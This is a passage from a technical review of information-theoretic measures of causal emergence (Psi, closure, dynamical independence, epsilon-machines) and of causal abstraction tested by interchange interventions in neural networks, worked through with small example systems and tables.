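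Yuan and colleagues describe three pure cases. If A, B and Y are always equal, all the information A and B provide about Y is redundant. If Y copies A and is independent of B, all of it is unique to A. If A and B are independent random bits and Y is their parity, all of it is synergistic, because knowing only one bit leaves both values of Y equally likely.

Most cases are mixed, and ordinary mutual information then does not settle the four terms. I(A;Y) is the redundant information plus what is unique to A, and I(B;Y) is the redundant information plus what is unique to B. Together with the total, that makes three equations for four unknowns. They fix only the difference between synergy and redundancy:

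synergistic − redundant = I(A,B;Y) − I(A;Y) − I(B;Y)

For example, suppose that A and B are independent units, each on half of the time, and Y is whether both are on. The pair carries 0.81 bits about Y and each unit alone carries 0.31 bits, so synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.19 bits. Calculating synergy and redundancy separately requires a redundancy function, a rule for how much of the information counts as shared. Minimum mutual information, a common choice, takes the smaller of I(A;Y) and I(B;Y). Another option treats independent sources as sharing no information.

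| Rule | Redundant | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum mutual information | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| No redundancy between independent sources | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Both rows add up to 0.81 bits, and we cannot use the data to choose between them. Every rule has some drawback, such as the seemingly odd redundancy between two unrelated units here. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three properties, each extending a basic principle of information theory, cannot all hold together, although any two can.

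### When a macro variable counts as emergent

Let X be the micro-state, with parts X¹ to Xⁿ, and let V be a macro variable that supervenes on it. Rosas and colleagues call V causally emergent if it has unique information about the later micro-state, meaning information that no single part has. They also define stricter versions, in which emergence of order k requires that no group of k or fewer parts has the information. The parity of three random bits, if it persists, is emergent of order 2 because no two of the bits together give any information about it. Most applications use order 1, which excludes only single parts.

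A system provably has an emergent macro variable if and only if its parts carry synergistic information about the next micro-state. The amount of synergy is also an upper limit on how emergent any macro variable can be. One can therefore, in principle, measure a system's capacity for emergence without proposing a macro variable, but this requires a redundancy function and a great deal of data. The number of terms in the decomposition grows rapidly, from 4 for two sources to 18 for three, 166 for four and more than 7.8 million for six.

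The theory distinguishes two forms of emergence. In downward causation, V has unique information about the future of an individual part. In causal decoupling, V has unique information about its own future, and no individual part contains that information, either now or later. Rosas and colleagues compare a purely decoupled variable to a "statistical ghost" that perpetuates itself without influencing any individual part or being influenced by one.

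These names suggest more than the definitions require. For example, an AND gate with two independent inputs switches on only when both are on. The variable "both inputs are on" carries 0.81 bits about the gate's next state, while the inputs taken separately carry a total of 0.62 bits. This difference is enough to count as downward causation, even though only the two inputs act on the gate. "Downward causation" here means that the effect depends on a combination of parts, which is true of almost any unit in a neural network.

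Whether a variable is emergent also depends on how one divides the system, as the parity example showed. Mediano and colleagues consider this dependence desirable, because an account of how wholes relate to parts should give a different answer when the parts are different. Their argument is reasonable for a flock, where the birds are the obvious parts, but it helps less with neural networks. A researcher who re-expresses the activations in new coordinates needs an independent reason for treating one set of coordinates as the parts.

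### Three practical criteria

To avoid estimating the full decomposition, Rosas and colleagues derive three quantities from mutual information between pairs of variables. With t for the present and t′ for a later time, they are:

Psi = I(V at t; V at t′) − Σⱼ I(Xʲ at t; V at t′)

Delta = maxⱼ [ I(V at t; Xʲ at t′) − Σᵢ I(Xⁱ at t; Xʲ at t′) ]

Gamma = maxⱼ I(V at t; Xʲ at t′)

Psi is how well the macro variable predicts its own future, minus the sum of how well each part predicts the macro variable's future. Delta makes the same comparison for the future of each part and takes the largest difference. Gamma is how well the macro variable predicts the future of the single part it predicts best.

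If Psi is above zero, V is causally emergent. The sum includes, at least once, any information that a single part carries about V's future, so subtracting the sum removes all of it. Whatever remains must come from several parts jointly. Similarly, a positive Delta establishes downward causation, and a positive Psi with a Gamma of exactly zero establishes causal decoupling. None of these conditions is necessary, so a Psi of zero or below does not rule out emergence.

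Four small systems show how the criteria behave. In the first three, A and B start in each of their four joint states equally often, and V is their parity. In the fourth, V is the average activity of ten identical units.

| System | Psi | Delta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B change at random, but their parity persists | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The parity sets the next value of A, and B is random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
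| A and B each keep their own value | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ten copies of one persistent bit | −9 | −9 | 1 |

When the parity persists, a state of 00 leads to 00 or 11 with equal probability, and a state of 01 leads to 01 or 10. The present parity determines the future parity, so it provides 1 bit of information about it. Neither A nor B alone provides any, so Psi = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. Gamma is zero because each unit's next value is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the present parity, so this is causal decoupling.

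When the parity sets the next value of A, the parity is emergent by definition, because it predicts that value perfectly and neither unit does so alone. Delta detects this emergence, but Psi is zero. B's next value is random, so the next parity is random too, and the present parity does not predict it.

The criteria give a more troubling result for the system in which A and B each keep their own value. The two units could be unconnected memory cells. Their parity persists because both values persist, and it cannot be determined from either cell alone, so Psi is 1 bit and Gamma is 0. The criteria therefore classify the parity as causally decoupled from its parts, although the persistence of each part fully explains it. Psi can also be positive for an ordinary average. For ten independent units with normally distributed activity, each with a correlation of 0.9 between successive values, Psi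 for the average is about 0.59 bits, even though no unit affects any other. A positive Psi shows that information about V's future is spread over several parts, but not that those parts interact.

Rosas and colleagues applied their criteria for causal emergence to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. They set up collisions between stable patterns, called particles, on a grid of 225 cells, and used the types of particle present as the macro variable. Psi was 0.58 and Gamma was 0.009, compared with 0.99 for the information that the particle types carried about their own future. They also trained a decoder to estimate the position of a macaque's wrist from public recordings of its brain activity, made with 64 electrodes. With the decoder's output as the macro variable, Psi was 1.275 over 8 milliseconds.

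Both values are clearly positive, but Gamma is not exactly zero in either case, so the evidence for decoupling is only suggestive. The macaque result is also less surprising than it sounds, because a wrist hardly moves in 8 milliseconds. A good decoder's next output therefore resembles its present one, while a single electrode predicts both poorly. Psi confirms that the movement signal is distributed across electrodes, which is why Rosas and colleagues needed a decoder that combined them.

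### Subtracting the same information ten times

For the ten copies of one persistent bit, the average activity is always 0 or 1 and carries 1 bit of information about its own future. Each unit carries the same bit, and Psi subtracts that bit once for each unit, so Psi = 1 − 10 = −9. It would be right to conclude that there is no emergence here, since any one unit predicts as well as the average does. But Psi should subtract only 1 bit, because the ten units together carry only 1 bit.

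This double-counting can hide real emergence in a mixed system. Suppose a network contains the ten copies plus two random bits whose parity persists, and the macro variable records both the average activity of the copies and the parity. The macro variable carries 2 bits about its own future, and the ten copies again contribute 10 bits to the sum, so Psi = 2 − 10 = −8, even though the parity is just as emergent as it was in the two-bit system. Psi would be 1 if the macro variable were the parity alone, which is one reason for using algorithms that search for the macro variable with the highest Psi.

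Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct Psi by adding back what it subtracts too often. If all n parts share some information about V's future, Psi subtracts it n times instead of once. Their first-order correction is therefore

corrected Psi = Psi + (n − 1) × (information common to all parts)

For the ten copies this gives −9 + 9 × 1 = 0, the right answer.

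The first-order correction leaves the mixed system's value at −8. The two random bits carry no information about the macro variable's future, so no information is common to all twelve parts. If even one part is uninformative, the correction has no effect. Neural networks often contain such parts, for example units that output zero for every input in the dataset.

Higher orders fix this by including smaller groups of parts. The correction of order q includes groups as small as n − q + 1 parts and adjusts for information that belongs to several groups. For example, the second order adds back n − 2 times the information shared by each group of n − 1 parts, and changes the multiplier on the information common to all parts from n − 1 to n − 1 − n(n − 2). In the mixed system, the third order is the first to include groups of ten. One of these groups is the ten copies, which share 1 bit, and the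 correction adds that bit back nine times. Psi becomes −8 + 9 = 1 bit, which is the contribution of the parity.

### The flocking test

Sas and colleagues tested the correction on a standard computer model of flocking. Ten simulated birds move at the same speed on a square surface whose opposite edges join up. Each bird steers towards the centre of the flock, aligns its direction with its neighbours' and avoids getting too close to them. The researchers varied only the strength of avoidance and ran 20 simulations at each of three settings. They used the flock's centre of mass as the macro variable and measured prediction one time step ahead. Before calculating Psi, they replaced the birds' positions with changes in their distance from the centre, which removes some of the information that the birds share simply by flying together.

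| Avoidance | Behaviour | Psi | Psi after first-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | rigid flock, circling | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Intermediate | flocks form and dissolve | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| High | almost random | 0.34 | barely changed |

The correction made the largest difference where the birds moved most alike. It raised Psi for the rigid flock by 2.05. Uncorrected Psi subtracts the information that all ten birds share about the centre's next movement nine extra times, so this shared information was about 0.23. The correction also reduced the standard deviation of Psi between runs of the rigid flock from 1.65 to 0.21.

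Sas and colleagues then analysed recordings of six schools of ten Japanese sweetfish in a shallow tank. The average Psi was −0.01 before the correction and 0.98 after it. Delta stayed negative, at −1.10, so there was no sign of downward causation.

These results are good evidence that double-counting caused the low values, but weaker evidence that the corrected values are right, because nobody has independently measured how emergent a flock is. Sas and colleagues judged the outcomes partly by appearance, and had expected the intermediate flock to score highest. It did after the first-order correction, but the rigid flock scored highest after the full correction. They suggest that redundancy may drive emergence in the rigid flock, and say that a firm conclusion would need more simulations. They also describe the redundancy at higher orders as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with the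 change in ranking. Another problem is that the almost random birds have a positive Psi with or without the correction. This may be because an average can have a positive Psi even when its parts barely influence one another, as in the example of ten independent units.

### What the correction costs

The number of groups rises steeply with the order of the correction. For a layer of 500 units, the first order needs one redundancy term and the second needs about 500 more. The third adds 124,750 groups of 498 units, and the fourth adds more than 20 million groups of 497. Low orders may not be enough for networks of this size. In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) used a second-order correction on a network of 500 units and still found a negative Psi throughout training, so they interpret only its changes. A rise in Psi does not necessarily mean that synergy has increased,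 because Psi can also rise when units become less redundant.

The correction also has the disadvantage of requiring researchers to choose a redundancy function. They can use uncorrected Psi without choosing one because it is a valid criterion for any decomposition that satisfies a short list of properties. Sas and colleagues chose minimum mutual information, which is fast to compute and behaves much like the alternatives when the variables are normally distributed. They say that different functions tend to give qualitatively similar results, but advise interpreting them with care.

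With this choice, the full correction has a very simple form. Adding and subtracting the minimum for every possible group leaves only the largest of the individual values, so

fully corrected Psi = I(V at t; V at t′) − maxⱼ I(Xʲ at t; V at t′)

The formula removes the need to go through the groups. It correctly gives 0 for the ten copies and 1 bit for the mixed system. It also shows that the correction makes the test easier to pass, because the macro variable only has to predict its own future better than the single best part does, instead of beating the sum of all its parts. A rigid flock can therefore score so well because its centre is highly predictable, while one bird is still an imperfect guide to it.

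The corrected criterion also accepts many uninteresting variables. Suppose two units in a large network each keep their own independent value, and the macro variable is a list of the two values. The macro variable carries 2 bits about its own future, and each unit carries 1 bit about it. Uncorrected Psi is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, but the fully corrected value is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Minimum mutual information counts 1 bit as shared because the units carry equal amounts of information, even though they carry different bits. A rule that allows no redundancy between independent sources would leave Psi at 0. The correction therefore removes false negatives but can add false positives, and how many it adds depends on the redundancy function.

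Adopting the stricter rule alone does not solve the problem, because decompositions with more than two sources run into contradictions. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives an example in which the sources are two independent random bits and their parity, and the target is all three together. The sources carry 2 bits in total, since any two of them determine the third. But any decomposition that keeps the framework's other axioms and one further property contains three terms of 1 bit each, which add up to 3 bits. Minimum mutual information avoids this contradiction, but only because it assigns 1 bit of shared information to all three sources, even though any two of them are independent. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two systems that have the same value for every term but different total information.

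### Prediction or causation

Researchers can calculate psi from a recording of a brain or a flock, without doing experiments. A common objection is that psi therefore measures prediction instead of causation. Rosas and colleagues largely accept this for recorded data, and write that causality in such cases should be understood in the economist Clive Granger's sense, as the ability to predict.

Mediano and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that the mathematics does not depend on where the probabilities come from, because all the quantities follow from the joint distribution of present and future states. The results can have an interventionist meaning if the transition probabilities are those an experimenter would get by setting each present state, and if two technical conditions hold. The causal Markov condition requires that, given its direct causes, a variable is statistically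 independent of everything except its effects. Faithfulness requires that no causal influences cancel out exactly. Mediano and colleagues also argue that correlation misleads because of hidden variables, so the predictive and interventionist analyses coincide if an investigator measures everything relevant.

Even when a researcher can record every unit and every input of a neural network, the individual terms in Psi can be the same for networks with different causal structures. Ten copies of one persistent bit could come from a storage network, where all ten units start out equal and each keeps its own value, or from a leader network, where one unit keeps its value and the other nine copy it at every step. The recordings are identical, so Psi is −9 for both.

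An intervention distinguishes the two networks. Flipping one of the nine followers in the leader network doesn't change the future average, because the follower returns to the leader's value at the next step. Flipping the same unit in the storage network changes the average permanently. Although the follower has no effect on the macro variable's future, Psi still counts 1 bit for it because its value matches the leader's. The recording includes all ten units, so no hidden variable is involved, and a little noise in the copying would change the numbers only slightly. The follower is counted because Psi is calculated from each unit separately, whereas a Granger analysis would measure how much the follower adds once the leader's value is known.

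An interventional version of Psi would have to set the units independently of one another, so that none of them could predict the future merely by matching another. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* develops this idea using effective information (EI). With two sources set independently and evenly, it finds that redundancy disappears. The unique information of each source is then its own EI, and

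synergistic = EI of both sources together − EI of A − EI of B

This measure resembles Psi but avoids the double-counting. For the two-unit network in which "both on" persists and the other three states mix at random, it equals 0.81 − 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.19 bits. Psi for "both on" has the same value when the four states are equally frequent.

Whether redundancy disappears depends on the redundancy function. Minimum mutual information would give 0.31 bits of redundancy in that network, even under independent interventions. The choice of function also changes the result for the two unconnected memory cells. With their complete next state as the target, the interventional synergy is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 bits, so by this measure they have no capacity for emergence, whereas Psi for their parity is 1 bit. The theory of Rosas and colleagues requires that synergy about a macro variable never exceed synergy about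 the complete state it is computed from, which rules out the interventional decomposition. An interventional Psi would therefore need a revised theory as well as new data.

It would also require choosing how to set the macro variable and how often to set each value, the same choices that made EI controversial. If each value were set equally often, it could be criticized for counting transitions that may never happen, as Rosas and colleagues criticize Hoel's approach. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) instead decomposes causal effects directly, but the number of terms grows as fast as in the original decomposition.

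Using the frequencies in the data limits Psi to states that the network reaches, but it also makes Psi depend on the data. In the same two-unit network, how often "both on" occurs depends on how often the network starts there. Psi for "both on" is 0.19 bits when the network spends a quarter of its time in that state, 0.08 bits when it spends half, and −0.05 bits when it spends nine tenths, although the transition rule and the macro variable are the same in all three cases. A Psi value for a neural network is therefore only meaningful together with the inputs that produced the activations, and changing those inputs alone can reverse its sign.

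## Closure: when the micro-state adds nothing to the macro prediction

A macro variable is closed if, once you know its present value, also knowing the micro-state doesn't help you predict its next value. This is the definition closest to what people usually mean by autonomy. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a computer running c = a + b, where the value of c depends on a and b but not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors.

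Psi compares a macro variable with the parts one at a time, but closure compares it with the complete micro-state. The comparison uses conditional mutual information, the information that two variables share once a third is known:

leak = I(next macro value; present micro-state | present macro value)

The leak is zero for a closed variable and positive for any other. It cannot be negative, because extra information never makes the best possible prediction worse.

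### A leak in the four-state chain

In the chain where states 1, 2 and 3 move at random among themselves and state 4 stays put, the grouping {1,2,3}, {4} is closed. If the chain is in {1,2,3}, it will stay there, so knowing which of the three states it is in adds nothing to the prediction of its next group.

Suppose that state 1 moves to 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability, and the other states behave as before. The chance of reaching state 4 is now 1/3 from state 1 and zero from states 2 and 3. If all four states are equally likely, someone who sees only that the chain is in the group has to average these chances, which gives 1/9. That leaves 0.503 bits of uncertainty about the next macro value, compared with an average of 0.306 bits for someone who sees the exact state. The chain is in the group three quarters of the time, so the leak is 0.75 × (0.503 − 0.306), or about 0.15 bits.

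The forecast of 1/9 is still right on average. Out of 900 visits to the group, about 100 lead to state 4, but all of them come from the 300 or so visits to state 1. The leak measures how much worse predictions are, on average, without knowing which state in the group was visited. It equals the difference in cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss for language models, between the best predictor that uses only the macro variable and the best one that uses the micro-state. Here the macro variable leaves 0.38 bits of uncertainty about its next value, and knowing the micro-state would remove about two fifths of that.

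A grouping with a small leak at one step can still produce a larger forecast error later. In the chain with states x, y and z, the grouping with the highest EI leaks only 0.07 bits when the three states are equally likely, but the macro model's two-step forecast of the probability of reaching z is about a third too low.

The leak also depends on how often each state occurs. If the altered four-state chain runs for long enough, it gets stuck in state 4, and from then on the next state is always 4. A long recording would therefore show almost no leak, even though the rule has not changed.

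### Lumpable chains

Markov chains allow a test that doesn't depend on these frequencies. A chain is strongly lumpable for a grouping if the groups form a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities whatever the starting probabilities. This holds when all states in the same group have the same total probability of moving to each group. In the original four-state chain, states 1, 2 and 3 all stay in their group with probability 1. In the altered chain, state 1 stays in the group with probability only 2/3, so the test fails. A leak of zero implies lumpability as long as every state has some chance of occurring. Rosas and colleagues note that most coarse-grainings of a Markov chain destroy the Markov property, so most groupings are not lumpable.

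A chain is weakly lumpable if the groups form a Markov chain for at least some starting probabilities. An example from the same paper shows that this is not enough for closure. States 1 and 3 each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 each lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. Group A contains states 1 and 2, and group B contains 3 and 4. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of As and Bs looks exactly like tosses of a fair coin. But the micro-state determines the next group, because 1 and 3 always lead to A while 2 and 4 always lead to B. The leak is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for a variable with two values.

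The opposite mistake is to reject a macro variable whose next value can be predicted from its history but not from its present value alone. Suppose a system cycles through four states, a, b, c and d, and the macro variable records whether it is in {a,b} or {c,d}. The variable's present value doesn't determine whether it will change at the next step, so the leak is again 1 bit, but its last two values do. Rosas and colleagues therefore define closure using the whole past of both levels, and by that definition the variable is closed.

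### Dynamical independence

Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, turn closure into a method for discovering macro variables. They measure the leak as the transfer entropy from the micro level to the macro level:

T = H(next macro | past macro) − H(next macro | past macro and past micro)

A macro variable with T = 0 is dynamically independent. Many systems have no such variable of a given size, so Barnett and Seth also look for the variables with T closest to 0.

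Transfer entropy stays the same under any reversible change of coordinates. This gives it an advantage over Psi for neural networks, because the result doesn't depend on which directions in the activations a researcher treats as the parts. Barnett and Seth also allow for an environment by including its past in both terms. A researcher studying a recurrent network that reads text would need this version. Otherwise the micro-state could help predict the macro variable just because it carries information about earlier words, which helps predict the next ones.

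In a noise-free network with discrete states, the past micro-state and inputs fully determine the macro variable, so the second term is zero. The leak is then the uncertainty about the macro variable that remains given its own past and the inputs, so a closed variable must be perfectly predictable from these. With continuous activations, the transfer entropy of a deterministic system diverges. Barnett and Seth propose either adding noise and letting it shrink towards zero, or directly requiring the macro variable to follow a deterministic rule of its own.

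They work out the method in full for linear systems. In the simplest case, each unit's next activity is a weighted sum of present activities plus noise. For example, suppose that

next A = 0.5 A + 0.3 B + noise

next B = 0.3 A + 0.5 B + noise

Adding the two lines shows that the next sum is 0.8 times the present sum, plus noise. The sum is closed, because knowing A and B separately does not improve the forecast of the next sum. The difference is also closed, with a factor of 0.2. A alone is not closed, because B helps predict A's next value.

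For larger systems, the macro variable is a projection of the n activities onto m directions. Barnett and Seth use a state-space model, in which hidden variables summarise everything in the past that matters for the future. From the model's coefficients they calculate two covariance matrices of the errors in predicting the macro variable, one using only its own past and the other using the full micro past. The leak is the logarithm of the ratio of their determinants. When the noise is normally distributed, the leak equals transfer entropy up to a constant factor.

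*Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) had already suggested finding macro variables by minimising such a quantity, and noted that several variables may be closer to closure together than separately. For example, if two activities rotate into each other, the pair can be predicted from its own past, but predicting either activity also requires the past of the other.

Barnett and Seth's search starts from a random projection, changes it slightly, and keeps the change unless the leak goes up. They tested it on nine variables split into modules of two, four and three, with one connection from the first module to the second and one from the second to the third. They made 100 runs for each value of m from 1 to 8. They found exact independence only at m = 2, for the first module, and at m = 6, for the first two modules together. Many runs got stuck at projections that were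 only locally the best, which Barnett and Seth regard as useful information about the system's structure.

The test shows that the search can recover a known answer, though a modest one. The first module is closed because nothing outside influences it, and its two members need not do anything together that they could not do separately. Closure may also be easy to find. Barnett and Seth count equations and conclude that if the next state of a linear system depends only on the present one, closed projections should generally exist at every size, although some solutions may involve complex numbers. If earlier states also matter, exact closure is the exception.

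The search handled about 20 variables within a day on a workstation, and about 100 after a faster preliminary search, but one layer of a language model has thousands of units. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) also noted that researchers had so far applied the framework only to linear systems. A network's activations pass through nonlinear functions, so a linear search can miss closed variables that are not linear projections.

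### Causal states and three kinds of closure

A leak shows that micro detail matters but doesn't identify which detail. Rosas and colleagues address this with computational mechanics, a theory that describes a process by the simplest machine that could generate it. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same predictions about the entire future. The causal states and the transitions between them form the process's ε-machine (epsilon-machine). In the original four-state chain, states 1, 2 and 3 give the same predictions, so the ε-machine has two causal states.

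A macro variable has an ε-machine of its own, which sorts macro pasts by the macro futures they predict. Rosas and colleagues add a υ-machine (upsilon-machine), which sorts micro pasts by the macro futures they predict. It keeps exactly the micro detail that makes a difference to the macro variable. With these machines they define three kinds of closure:

- Informational closure requires that the macro past predict the macro future as well as the micro past does.
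- Causal closure requires that the states of the macro variable's ε-machine and υ-machine match one to one.
- Computational closure requires that merging states of the micro-level ε-machine produce the macro variable's ε-machine.

Informational and causal closure are equivalent. A macro variable that grouped together two pasts with different macro futures would lose predictive information, so one that loses none must keep such pasts separate. Both kinds of closure also imply computational closure, provided that the macro variable is a function of the present micro-state alone.

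The converse fails, as the coin-toss example shows. A fair coin needs a machine with only one state, and merging all the micro-level causal states always produces one, so the variable is computationally closed despite its leak of 1 bit.

Some macro variables are not closed in any of these ways. Rosas and colleagues describe a chain with three states, in which a and b have identical futures and c never leads to b. The macro variable records only whether the chain is in state a. The longer the chain stays out of a, the more likely it is to be in c, so a good forecast must use the exact time since the chain was last in a. This makes the macro variable harder to model than the micro level, because it needs infinitely many causal states instead of two.

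Rosas and colleagues say that causal closure supports claims about interventions only if the micro level is fully observed and its transition probabilities still hold when someone intervenes. A recording may also leave out the states that an intervention would create. In the network where nine units copy a leader, the average activity is closed in any undisturbed recording. But if all ten units are on, switching off either the leader or one follower lowers the average to 0.9. The next average is 0 if the leader was switched off and 1 if a follower was.

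Closed variables can form nested levels. For example, a walker moves at random on a network with two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20, with stronger connections inside communities than between them. The walker's present community is enough to predict the next one, and the size of the present community is enough to predict the size of the next. The walk therefore has exact descriptions at three levels: node, community and community size.

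### A recurrent network with a closed macro variable

Rosas and colleagues also apply the theory to a Hopfield network, a classic recurrent model of memory. Its units take the values +1 and −1, and its weights store a set of patterns that the activity tends to settle into. The weight between two units is the product of their values in each pattern, summed over all the patterns and divided by the number of units. The macro variable is the list of overlaps between the current activity and each pattern. An overlap is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for the exact opposite and about 0 for unrelated activity.

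The proof of closure takes one step. Substituting the formula for the weights shows that the input to unit j is

inputⱼ = Σ over patterns of (value of unit j in the pattern) × (overlap with the pattern)

The overlaps determine each unit's input, and the input determines the unit's probability of being on. The overlaps therefore determine the probabilities of the entire next micro-state, and so of the next overlaps. With 100 units and one stored pattern, there are about 10³⁰ micro-states but only 101 possible overlaps, yet the overlap predicts its own future as well as the full micro-state does.

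Closure is exact in this nonlinear network because of how its weights were built. The same argument works for any recurrent network whose weight matrix has low rank, meaning that the units influence one another only through a few weighted sums of their activities. Training does not guarantee such weights, so in a trained network one would usually have to estimate how much the micro-state adds to the macro prediction.

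Estimating the leak is harder than defining it. Rosas and colleagues say the main obstacle to applying their theory to data from large systems is estimating large ε-machines. A simpler approach is to train one model to predict the macro variable from its own past and another to predict it from the micro-state, then compare their losses on new data. If the second model is too weak to use the micro detail, the leak will look smaller than it is, and the macro variable may appear closed when it isn't.

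### Ruling out trivial variables

A constant is trivially closed, and so is the full micro-state, because there is no further detail to add. Pure noise can also be closed. In one of Barnett and Seth's examples, a random signal drives a second variable but is not affected by it. The signal is dynamically independent even though its past does not predict its future. Barnett and Seth welcome this result because a researcher may want to find the noise in a system and factor it out. Identifying emergent variables, however, requires a further condition besides closure.

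One option is to require that the macro variable predict its own future. Non-trivial informational closure, a measure that Barnett and Seth trace to Bertschinger and colleagues (2006), subtracts the leak from the total information that the surroundings carry about a variable's next value. With the micro-state as the surroundings, the result is the information that the macro variable carries about its own next value. Constants and noise score zero, but no macro variable can score higher than the full micro-state, so the macro variable must also be required to be smaller than the micro-state.

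Rosas and colleagues offer another way to sort closed variables, using the hierarchy of ε-machines. They check whether a variable's machine has more than one state and whether it differs from the micro-level machine. Constants and independent noise have one-state machines, while the full micro-state has the micro-level machine. Two copies of the same process count as one computation. The number of molecules in the left chamber of a two-chamber gas meets both criteria. At each step, one randomly chosen molecule may cross to the other chamber. The number on the left is closed, and its machine is simpler than the micro-level one, which tracks every molecule.

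Hoel combines a consistency test, which serves much the same purpose as closure, with a gain in determinism plus specificity. Applying the three requirements to the same variables shows where their results differ.

| Closed macro variable | Predicts itself | Has a machine of its own | Gains determinism plus specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | no | no | undefined |
| Independent noise | no | no | no |
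| Full micro-state of the four-state chain | yes | no | no |
| Grouping {1,2,3}, {4} | yes | no | yes |

Under Hoel's theory, the grouping produces a large gain, while for Rosas and colleagues it is the same two-state machine in a more compact form. The same is true of the Hopfield network with one stored pattern, if its units are noisy, because two states then have the same future only when their overlaps with the pattern are equal, and always when they are. The disagreement is about whether merging states with identical futures reveals a new level or only simplifies the description. The second view seems more accurate, because the merger discards nothing that could affect any later state, although simplifying a description of 10³⁰ states makes the network much easier to study.

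A different proposal, Seth's G-emergence, adds the leak to a measure of how much a variable's own past improves predictions of it from the micro-state. Barnett and Seth point out that this second term is zero for any coarse-graining, because the micro past already contains the macro past. Only the leak remains, so among coarse-grainings G-emergence is highest where closure fails most.

### Closure without positive Psi, and the reverse

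Psi and closure can change in opposite directions, so Psi is not a reliable choice for the further requirement. The table compares them for the two-unit network behind the four-state chain, with "both on" as the macro variable. It also shows the gain in EI from the grouping.

| Network | Leak (bits) | Psi (bits) | EI gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, four states equally frequent | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
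| Original, "both on" nine tenths of the time | 0 | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| Altered (00 leads to 00, 01 or 11), four states equally frequent | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.03 |

In the second row, the macro variable is closed, but Psi is negative because of double-counting.

In the third row, the change that breaks closure nearly doubles Psi. The macro variable's information about its own future falls from 0.81 to 0.54 bits, and each unit's information about that future falls from 0.31 to 0.09 bits. Psi rises because the two units together lose more information than the macro variable does. A high Psi therefore does not mean that a forecaster can safely ignore the micro-state. In this network, a forecaster who did so would miss that 00 is the only other state that can lead to "both on".

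## Causal abstraction: testing a high-level account by intervention

Causal abstraction tests a proposed account of what a network computes, for example that it adds two numbers and then adds a third. Researchers make changes inside the network and check whether the effects match those the account predicts. They don't need such experiments to calculate Psi or the leak, which require only a recording of the undisturbed system.

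### Causal models and the commuting condition

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. For example, a model that adds three numbers could have inputs x, y and z, an intermediate variable S = x + y, and an output S + z. An intervention replaces one of the rules with a fixed value. If S is set to 9, it no longer depends on x and y, so the output becomes 9 + z. A neural network is also a causal model, with units as the variables and the weights and activation functions as the rules.

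To compare the two, one needs an abstraction map, τ, which translates the network's states into values of the high-level variables, and a second map, ω, which translates interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(network run under i) = high-level model run under ω(i)

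For a high-level model to be a causal abstraction of a network, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the high-level model. Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this commutation condition in 2017 under the name exact transformation. Beckers and Halpern developed stricter versions in 2019, and a group around Atticus Geiger brought the theory to neural networks. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose causal abstraction as an answer to the old philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation.

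*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact transformation does not specify where in the network each high-level variable is located. Constructive abstraction, one of the stricter versions, specifies this by assigning each high-level variable its own set of units. The sets do not overlap, and some units may not belong to any of them.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that takes four binary inputs, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if the two answers match. A small network with two hidden layers implements it. One pair of units in the first layer computes the positive parts of x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. The two units have equal values only when the inputs are equal, so this pair corresponds to the circuit's variable "the first two are equal". Another pair does the same for the last two inputs.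 The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit, although the output depends on it.

The condition also applies to Markov chains if an intervention means setting the present state, in which case it amounts to strong lumpability. In the network where nine units copy a leader, the average activity fails this condition, even though it looks closed in a recording.

### Swapping a value between two runs

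A researcher can easily set S to 9 in the high-level model, but usually doesn't know which activation values in the network stand for 9. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by copying the values from a run on another input, one for which S is 9.

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, x, y and z, and the hypothesis is that a certain group of its units holds S = x + y. The researcher picks a base input, (1,2,3), and a source input, (4,5,6). They run the network on the source and record the group's activations, then run it on the base, overwrite the group's activations with the recorded ones and let the network finish. Without the swap, the network outputs 6 on the base. In the high-level model, the swap sets S to the source's value, 4 + 5 = 9, and leaves z at 3, so the network should output 12 if the hypothesis is right.

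A single success is weak evidence, because each number in this source is 3 larger than the corresponding number in the base, so replacing any two raises the total by 6. A less regular source, such as (4,6,9), distinguishes the hypotheses.

| What the swapped units hold | Output with source (4,5,6) | Output with source (4,6,9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
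| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore use many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the high-level model's output after the same swap. In the example, if the inputs are digits from 0 to 9, all equally likely, units that hold y + z would score only 6.7% on the hypothesis that they hold x + y. With a yes-or-no output, a wrong hypothesis can score about 50% by chance. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses IIA to study how the language model Llama adds.

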